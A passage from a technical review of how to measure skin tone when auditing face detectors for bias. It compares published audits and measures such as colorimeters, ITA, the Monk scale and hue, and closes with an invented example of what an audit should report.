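| Test set | Lighter faces | Darker faces | MTCNN difference (points) | RetinaFace difference (points) |
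|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 1,042 | 149 | −1 | −2 |
| WIDER FACE | 7,130 | 1,389 | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| FHIBE | 3,892 | 7,049 | 5.5 | −0.5 |

COCO has too few darker-skinned people to show whether the detectors perform differently by skin tone, since the standard error for that group could be as large as 4 points. The other two sets differ in more than skin tone. WIDER FACE has many small faces from crowds, while FHIBE has one or two people per photograph, often close to the camera. The choice of test set changed MTCNN's difference between skin-tone groups by several points and reversed the sign of RetinaFace's, so a single figure for either detector would be misleading. MTCNN had the bigger difference on both of the larger sets, which is consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that less accurate detectors tend to have larger differences between groups.

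The other audits can be compared mainly by direction:

| Audit | How people were grouped | What was measured | Result for the darkest-skinned or Black group |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* | Raters' labels, I–III and IV–VI | Change when images are damaged | Worse for all six detectors, but no difference in dim light |
| Kartynnik | Annotators' labels, five groups | Recall | Too few misses to tell |
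| Google | Annotators' labels, scale not named | Recall | Differences under 3 points, direction not given |
| Mittal and colleagues | Six colour names | Faces found at an IoU of 0.6 | Not distinguishable from chance |
| Yang and colleagues | Annotators' labels, probably six groups | Recall over ten IoU thresholds | Slightly worse |
| Moussi and colleagues | Perceived ethnicity | Recall over IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.65 | Worse by 3 to 4 points, more if absent from training |
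| Xiang and colleagues, FHIBE | Swatches people chose themselves | Recall over ten IoU thresholds | Worse for MTCNN, no difference for RetinaFace |

In audits with enough faces to show a clear difference, the darkest-skinned or Black group had the lower score. This was true whether faces were grouped by labels assigned from photos, perceived ethnicity or self-chosen swatches. An annotator who mistakes shadow for dark skin could create a false gap in photo-assigned labels, but is less likely to do so when judging ethnicity, and self-chosen swatches involve no annotator if the groups are natural skin tones. Because the three methods have different weaknesses, labelling errors alone are unlikely to have created the pattern.

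These audits don't show that skin tone causes the disparities. All three ways of grouping people also separate them partly by ancestry, and so by hair, facial features and where the photographs were taken. Two of the results also come from WIDER FACE, so if its photographs of Black people happen to be harder for detectors, both results will be affected. Moussi and colleagues used the existing labels for blur, pose and occlusion to balance the difficulty of their test images, but those labels are coarse.

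The differences these audits found can't be ranked by size. Moussi and colleagues report a standard deviation of 2.4 points between ethnic groups when YOLOv5 was trained on all four, and Yang and colleagues report 0.96 between skin-tone groups for the larger RetinaFace. These results aren't evidence that detectors are less even by ethnicity than by skin tone, because the two teams used different detectors, IoU thresholds, numbers of groups and selections of WIDER FACE images. The corruption audit is even less comparable, because its 25% is a relative increase in the chance that a detector's output changes.

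Even the audits published in 2025 and 2026 tested detectors that were several years old. MTCNN dates from 2016, RetinaFace from 2019 and YOLOv5 from 2020. In FHIBE, the newer of the two detectors had no measurable gap. That is encouraging, but with only two detectors, the result could reflect how each was trained as much as when.

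## Choosing and reporting a skin measure for a new audit

Most published audits used skin labels that their images already had or that annotators could add cheaply. Someone planning a new audit can choose the measure before collecting any images, and the right choice depends on the audit's question.

### Matching the measure to the question

Suppose a company runs a face detector on a camera at a building entrance that is poorly lit in the evening. The detector misses 20% of faces that appear very dark in the image and 1% of all other faces. Among evening visitors, 30% of dark-skinned people's faces appear very dark in the image, compared with 5% of light-skinned people's faces. The detector therefore misses 6.7% of dark-skinned evening visitors and about 2% of light-skinned ones.

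The engineer who maintains the detector can check whether it fails on dark pixels by grouping faces by apparent skin colour, such as the average L\* of the facial pixels. The contrast between 20% and 1% suggests that better exposure or more dark training images would help. But if the engineer compares only faces that look equally dark, the gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned visitors disappears, even though the detector misses dark-skinned visitors more than three times as often.

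The company's managers want to know whether the system works for dark-skinned people in the conditions at the door. They need a measure of each person's skin that doesn't change with the light, and the best one available is an instrument reading of skin colour.

To find out whether a system disadvantages a legally protected group, the auditor should ask people their race or ethnicity, using the categories that apply in the country concerned. The WIDER-FAIR team chose ethnicity partly for this legal reason, although they judged it from photographs. Skin tone can't stand in for race because, as Monk stresses, people in the same racial category differ widely in skin tone. US employment law names colour as well as race, so some audits will need to measure both. An auditor who puts both into one regression should measure skin colour accurately, or the estimate for race may include part of skin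 colour's effect, as it did in the Maryland simulation.

### Colorimeter readings

To measure skin colour, a tester holds a device flat against the cheek or forehead, avoiding veins and freckles, and takes a reading within seconds. *Best Practices for Measuring Skin Color in Surveys* (Gordon, Branigan and colleagues, 2024) compared three devices on 102 university students. The last column gives the agreement between repeated L\* readings of the same cheek, where 1 means identical readings.

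| Device | Price at the time | Agreement on L\* |
|---|---|---|
| Konica Minolta CM-700d | About $14,000 | 1.00 |
| Labby | About $1,200 | 0.95 |
| Nix Pro 2 | $349 | 0.98 |

One reading is usually enough, and a second protects against the occasional outlier. The cheap devices ranked people much as the expensive Konica Minolta did, with correlations of about 0.9, but Labby tended to read lighter and Nix darker. An auditor should therefore use one model throughout and name it, because an L\* of 45 from one device may not mean the same as 45 from another. Cheeks also read lighter than foreheads, so the auditor should measure the same site on everyone. Only three of the students were Black, so the study provides little evidence about how the devices compare on dark skin.

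Recruiting people costs far more than the measuring device. Distinguishing a 2% miss rate from a 4% one requires 1,140 people in each of two groups, and measuring them all at five minutes per person would take 190 hours.

The readings don't depend on the test photographs, so the tester can photograph people at night, against a window or with their own phones without affecting anyone's label. This removes the main source of differential error.

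### L\* and ITA from photographs

An auditor without a colorimeter can photograph each person once with the same camera against a grey background. In Maryland, skin values measured this way correlated at 0.92 with colorimeter readings. The equipment is cheap, but the values depend on the camera. If an audit runs at two sites with different cameras, the auditor should measure a few dozen people at each site with the same colorimeter and use the readings to put both sites' values on the same scale. The auditor should use the reference photographs only to label people, and should test the detector on other images.

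L\* is a safer choice than the individual typology angle (ITA) if the colour of the light is uncertain. ITA also depends on yellowness (b\*), which changes with the lamp and the camera's colour settings. At the same L\*, a yellow cast makes light skin score darker and dark skin score lighter. For light skin with an L\* of 62, a rise in b\* from 12 to 20 lowers the ITA from 45° to 31°, which moves the person from the "light" class to "intermediate". For dark skin with an L\* of 40, a rise in b\* from 10 to 20 increases the ITA from −45° to −27°, which moves the person from "dark" to "brown".

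In ordinary photographs, both L\* and ITA measure only apparent colour. That suits the engineer at the building entrance but not the managers.

### The Monk scale

Monk chose the scale's ten shades using fieldwork in the United States and Brazil, software for generating faces, and world maps of skin tone and ultraviolet exposure. To use the scale in person, a tester prints the shades on a card, punches a hole in each, and moves the card over the skin to find the closest match. Annotators working from photographs choose a shade on screen. The scale is free, but the card needs colour-accurate printing.

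In a survey of 2,214 people in the United States, respondents considered the Monk scale more inclusive than Fitzpatrick's and about as inclusive as a 40-shade make-up range. This shows that people feel better represented by the Monk scale, but not that they use it accurately. Cook and colleagues provide better evidence on accuracy. They found that measured colour and race predicted people's Monk answers much better than they predicted their Fitzpatrick types.

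The shades are unevenly spaced, however. The colour codes in Monk's slides convert to these L\* values:

| Shade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L\* | 94 | 92 | 93 | 87 | 78 | 55 | 43 | 31 | 21 | 15 |

The three lightest shades are almost equally light, while shades 5 and 6 are 23 L\* units apart. The volunteers in Cook and colleagues' study had L\* values from about 30 to 70, a range that includes only shades 6, 7 and 8. The students in Gordon and colleagues' study averaged about 60, between shades 5 and 6. Many people therefore have no close match, and probably choose partly by a shade's position in the row. The pale shades may be easier to match in photographs, because cameras often brighten faces.

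Splitting the scale into 1–5 and 6–10 puts the boundary in the large gap between shades 5 and 6, where small differences in judgement determine which group many people are placed in. Treating shades 5 and 6 as a separate middle group would be better.

### How well annotators use the Monk scale

*Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness* tested annotators on MST-E, a set of 1,515 images of 19 people covering all ten shades. Photographers varied the lighting and poses but took each person's pictures within four hours, so a change in label couldn't be due to a tan. Monk decided the intended shade for each person. Trained annotators in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana then labelled the images, with five per country for each image.

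The median label was within one shade of Monk's for 18 of the 19 people, and on average it was 0.78 of a shade away in both good and poor light. This is good evidence that trained annotators can allow for lighting. But Monk also judged the tones by eye, so the test wouldn't reveal an error that Monk and the annotators shared. The agreement statistics, from 0.82 to 0.96 in individual regions, are high partly because the 19 people were chosen from across the whole scale, and very different skin tones are easy to rank.

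In an earlier part of the study, five photographers in India and five in the United States chose shades for the images. For one person, the Indian photographers tended to choose shades 3 to 5 and the Americans shades 5 to 7. The two groups differed significantly on only three images, and because each image was tested separately, chance could produce one or two such results. The larger crowd study also found that labels varied by region, and its evidence is more convincing.

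An annotator's profession can also affect their ratings. In a pilot, dermatologists tended to estimate the tone of skin hidden under clothing, whereas photographers judged the skin they could see and allowed for the lighting. The instructions for a face audit should therefore specify that annotators judge the skin of the face.

The study recommends ten annotators per image, two from each of five regions, for difficult images. Five are probably enough for good images, or when several images of a person contribute to one label. For 1,000 people with 15 images each, ten ratings per image would require 150,000 judgements, while five ratings per person would require 5,000.

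### Several shades for one person

*FACET* (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023) is Meta's test set of about 32,000 images showing 50,000 people. Three annotators judged each person's skin tone on the Monk scale, and each had to choose at least two neighbouring shades. The dataset records how often annotators chose each shade, so a user can see whether they agreed.

Recording several shades preserves ambiguity that a single choice would hide, but it complicates the results. The published counts include a person under every shade an annotator chose, and the average labelled person appears under about four. One missed detection can therefore lower the score for several shades, which blurs the differences between them.

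Gustafson and colleagues tested a detector that finds whole people, not faces. Its recall was 98.4% for shade 1 and 96.5% for shade 10 at an IoU of 0.5, and 85.0% and 80.4% at 0.75. The overlap between shades probably makes these differences smaller than they would be if each person had one accurate label.

Dividing each person's weight among the shades the annotators chose would avoid counting anyone more than once. If two annotators choose shades 6 and 7 and a third chooses 7 and 8, the person contributes one-third to shade 6, one-half to shade 7 and one-sixth to shade 8. A missed face then counts once in total across the scale, although some blurring between shades remains.

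About 37% of the people in FACET have their skin tone labeled as unknown. Annotators could choose this label when they couldn't judge skin tone, and these people may be small in the image, turned away or badly lit. An audit needs to report its results for them in a separate row.

### Why ten shades don't remove label errors

A longer scale can distinguish between dark-skinned people whom a Fitzpatrick label would group together. It doesn't make each judgement more accurate, and exact agreement usually falls when annotators have more choices. In *TrueSkin*, Lu (2025) tried both the Monk scale and an older 36-colour chart with six annotators, but fewer than 30% of images reached a valid consensus, so Lu switched to six named tones. In *Skin Tone in the Wild*, annotators often chose different Monk shades but were within one shade of each other 88% of the time.

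Lighting errors also remain with the Monk scale. Suppose a program assigns each face the Monk shade closest to it in lightness. Doubling the camera's exposure, an ordinary adjustment, then moves every face that matched one of the darker shades, 6 through 10, one shade lighter.

Leaving a gap between the groups reduces the effect of annotation errors. If an auditor compares shades 1–4 with 7–10, an annotator has to be wrong by at least three shades to move someone from one group to the other. The main comparison no longer depends on distinguishing shade 5 from shade 6, but it has a smaller sample. People with those two shades still belong in the report.

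### The colorimetric skin tone scale

Cook and colleagues designed their colorimetric skin tone scale to avoid the Monk scale's uneven spacing. They based its ten colours on the range of skin colours in earlier colorimeter readings. But when they compared people's answers with their measured skin colour, the new scale did only slightly better than the Monk scale.

The Monk scale is a good choice when people rate their own skin on a screen whose colours the auditor controls. It doesn't solve the problems of rating photographs. Cook and colleagues found that raters corrected for some of the colour variation between images but not for biases related to race. FACET, MST-E, the second Casual Conversations dataset and *Skin Tone in the Wild* all use the Monk scale, so an auditor who wants to compare results with them should probably use it too, and add colorimeter readings where possible.

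### Lightness plus hue

*Beyond Skin Tone* measures how red or yellow skin is with the hue angle:

hue = arctan(b\* / a\*)

A hue angle of 0° is red and 90° is yellow. The paper divides skin into redder and yellower at a hue angle of 55°, and into light and dark at an L\* of 60. In CelebAMask-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity photographs, 47% of faces were light and red, while 6% were dark and yellow. An auditor who balanced such a dataset by lightness alone could still have very few dark faces with yellower skin.

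Measuring hue also revealed differences in how software treated faces. The researchers ran Twitter's image-cropping algorithm on 22,500 pairs of faces and recorded which face it kept. Its choices implied a 61% preference for light skin over dark and a 58% preference for redder skin over yellower. The photographs were taken in a controlled setting, so the differences in hue are more likely to reflect skin than lighting.

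Smile detection was the clearest case in which measuring only lightness would have understated the effect of skin colour. The team edited faces with an image generator, then ran Microsoft's commercial classifier on them. On people who weren't smiling, its accuracy was 80.8% before the change in skin colour. Making the skin lighter reduced accuracy to 76.4%, and making it redder reduced it to 69.8%, because the classifier more often mistook redder faces for smiling ones. The editing could also have changed other features, so skin hue may not account for the whole drop.

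The face-verification results are weaker. Across three systems, accuracy differed by at most 1.1 percentage points between redder and yellower skin, a difference that could easily be due to chance because the test had only 1,000 pairs of images.

None of these experiments tested a face detector, and hue is harder to measure than lightness. Among the students Gordon and colleagues measured, redness on the cheek correlated at only 0.22 with redness on the inner arm. People's ratings of undertone also correlated weakly with the instrument readings, at 0.25 for yellowness and −0.30 for redness. In uncontrolled photographs, a warm lamp can make anyone look yellower. Hue is worth adding when an auditor has instrument readings or controlled photographs, but a difference found in web images may be due to the lighting.

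Changing the measure can also change who counts as dark. Cabanas and colleagues put faces in the dark group if their ITA was below 30°, which for typical skin means an L\* below about 60. Their lightness-and-hue method used an L\* below 37, with an extra rule for brown skin, and put only 52 of the 2,864 test images in the dark group. The same emotion classifier's precision on "surprise" in the dark group was 83% with ITA and 12% with the other method. This gap comes at least as much from the different boundaries and the tiny groups as from adding hue.

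### Automatic skin-tone classifiers

A program that estimates skin tone costs almost nothing to run on a million faces, and recent ones do more than average the pixel colors. *Skin Tone in the Wild* introduces SkinToneNet, a neural network trained on faces labeled with the Monk scale. The table shows how often its labels matched the human labels in several datasets.

| Test set | Same shade | Within one shade |
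|---|---|---|
| *Skin Tone in the Wild* | 43% | 87% |
| MST-E | 40% | 86% |
| FACET | 27% | 70% |
| Casual Conversations, second version | 26% | 71% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 28% |

SkinToneNet outperformed earlier programs that use all ten shades, several of which scored little better than random guessing. But on Casual Conversations, 29% of its labels were at least two shades away from the human labels. Harsh shadows, overexposure and coloured light caused some of its failures.

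The paper also explains why the reported accuracy of some skin-tone classifiers is close to 99%. If photographs of the same person appear in both the training and test data, a network can learn to recognise the person and repeat their label. When the researchers allowed this overlap, SkinToneNet scored 90% on the ordinary test set but only 36% on people it had never seen. An auditor should use a classifier's accuracy figures only if the developer kept all of each person's images in either the training data or the test data.

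SkinToneNet's accuracy to within one shade was 90% with whole images and 76% with skin alone, after adjusting for the number of people of each tone. The researchers suggest that the surroundings help it estimate the lighting. It might also use hair or facial features as clues to ancestry. If so, its labels would partly reflect race, as annotators' labels may.

Apparent skin colour can differ greatly from a person's true tone. In an example from Lu, red light makes a pale woman's skin look red except in a small area in the middle of her face. A program based on ITA matched the annotators' view of true tone for only 25% of the TrueSkin images, compared with about 17% for guessing among six classes. The program measured apparent colour, which often differs from true tone under TrueSkin's deliberately varied lighting.

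A network trained on TrueSkin did much better, at 74%, but this figure probably overstates how well it would work in an audit. An image generator produced 5,509 of the 7,299 images, so those images show no real person whose skin tone could be checked. The dataset also includes only images on which at least four of six annotators agreed, which leaves out many difficult cases. Five general-purpose AI models from 2024 and early 2025 scored 40% to 49% and tended to choose tones that were too light. Newer models may do better, but an auditor would need to test them against instrument measurements of people's skin colour.

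For now, a classifier is most useful for finding images that might show under-represented skin tones, so that people can label them. It is less suitable for assigning the skin-tone groups used in the final results.

### When Fitzpatrick labels are still reasonable

Some datasets, such as the first Casual Conversations dataset, already have Fitzpatrick labels, and their owners may be unable to contact the people shown. Testing a detector on such a dataset is better than not testing it. The auditor can have new annotators label a sample on the Monk scale to check how closely the Fitzpatrick groups match the new labels.

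Continuity with earlier audits is another good reason to report Fitzpatrick labels alongside a newer measure. Suppose an audit in 2023 found a 5-point gap with Fitzpatrick labels, and a new audit with Monk labels finds a 3-point gap. The detector may have improved, or the new images and labels may have made the gap look smaller. If the auditor also runs the new detector on the old images with the old labels and still finds a 5-point gap, the improvement is probably not real. Using both measures in one audit allows later audits to drop the old one.

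Fitzpatrick labels can also serve for coarse screening. Suppose a detector misses 10 of 500 people with lighter labels and 40 of 500 with darker ones. If the true groups are also equal in size, the gap disappears only if 15 of those 40 people were really lighter-skinned. That error rate would be unusually high, so the gap justifies a closer look. If the detector had missed 10 and 15 people instead, three wrong labels among the 15 would reverse the gap. A small gap in a screening test therefore doesn't show that the detector performs equally well on both groups.

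These reasons don't apply when an auditor is recruiting people for a new test set, because the auditor can then measure skin colour directly, at low cost and more accurately. They also don't justify conclusions about differences among dark-skinned people, because the scale divides them too coarsely.

### Standards and regulators

The 2024 international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 sets requirements for estimating and reporting how the performance of biometric systems varies across demographic groups. It also gives guidance on assigning people to those groups, including by physical measurement. The standard covers more than face detection because it concerns systems that enrol and recognise people, but its approach to planning and reporting a test is useful for face-detection audits. Auditors who follow it should state the edition and check for amendments.

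The US Food and Drug Administration has faced a similar measurement problem with pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin and can be less accurate for people with dark skin. Monk notes that the older recommendations called for at least two people or 15% of a test group to be "darkly pigmented" but did not clearly define the term. In 2022 an expert panel advised the agency to standardise how manufacturers assess skin pigmentation.

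The FDA responded with a draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, dated 7 January 2025. According to MedTech Dive, the draft recommends at least 150 participants, divided into three groups by skin tone. The FDA wants manufacturers to assess tone with both the Monk scale and ITA. An appendix covers printing the Monk colour charts.

The FDA's draft guidance on oximeters was still not final in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is a second-tier priority for the fiscal year ending in September 2027. The final version will only make recommendations to oximeter manufacturers, so it won't bind anyone testing a face detector. But combining a visual scale with an instrument, as the draft does, would also work well in a face audit, because the instrument can show whether people from different racial groups use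 the visual scale differently.

### What to report

An audit should publish enough detail for readers to repeat the comparison with different groups and judge whether label errors could explain the result. The table shows what to publish, using entries from an invented audit of 2,000 people with one test image each. The audit uses an IoU threshold of 0.5 and compares Monk shades 1–4 (light) with 7–10 (dark).

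| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Source of labels | Ten trained annotators, two in each of five countries, labelled each person from a separate, well-lit reference photograph |
| Question or chart used | "Which shade is closest to the skin of the face?", with the ten Monk shades shown from light to dark |
| Agreement | Two annotators chose the same shade 41% of the time and were within one shade 89% of the time; full cross-tabulation attached |
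| People per shade, 1 to 10 | 40, 160, 300, 380, 320, 280, 220, 160, 100, 40 |
| Misses per shade, before merging | 1, 3, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 8, 4 |
| Results after merging | Light 1.9%, medium 2.5%, dark 5.4% |
| Lighting of the scene | Dim: light 4.5%, dark 11.5%. Normal: light 1.3%, dark 3.8% |
| 95% intervals | Gap between dark and light: 3.5 points (1.3 to 5.6). Shade 10 alone: 10% missed (4% to 23%) |
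| Sensitivity to label error | With group sizes unchanged, the gap would disappear if about 11 of the 28 missed people labelled dark were really light-skinned |
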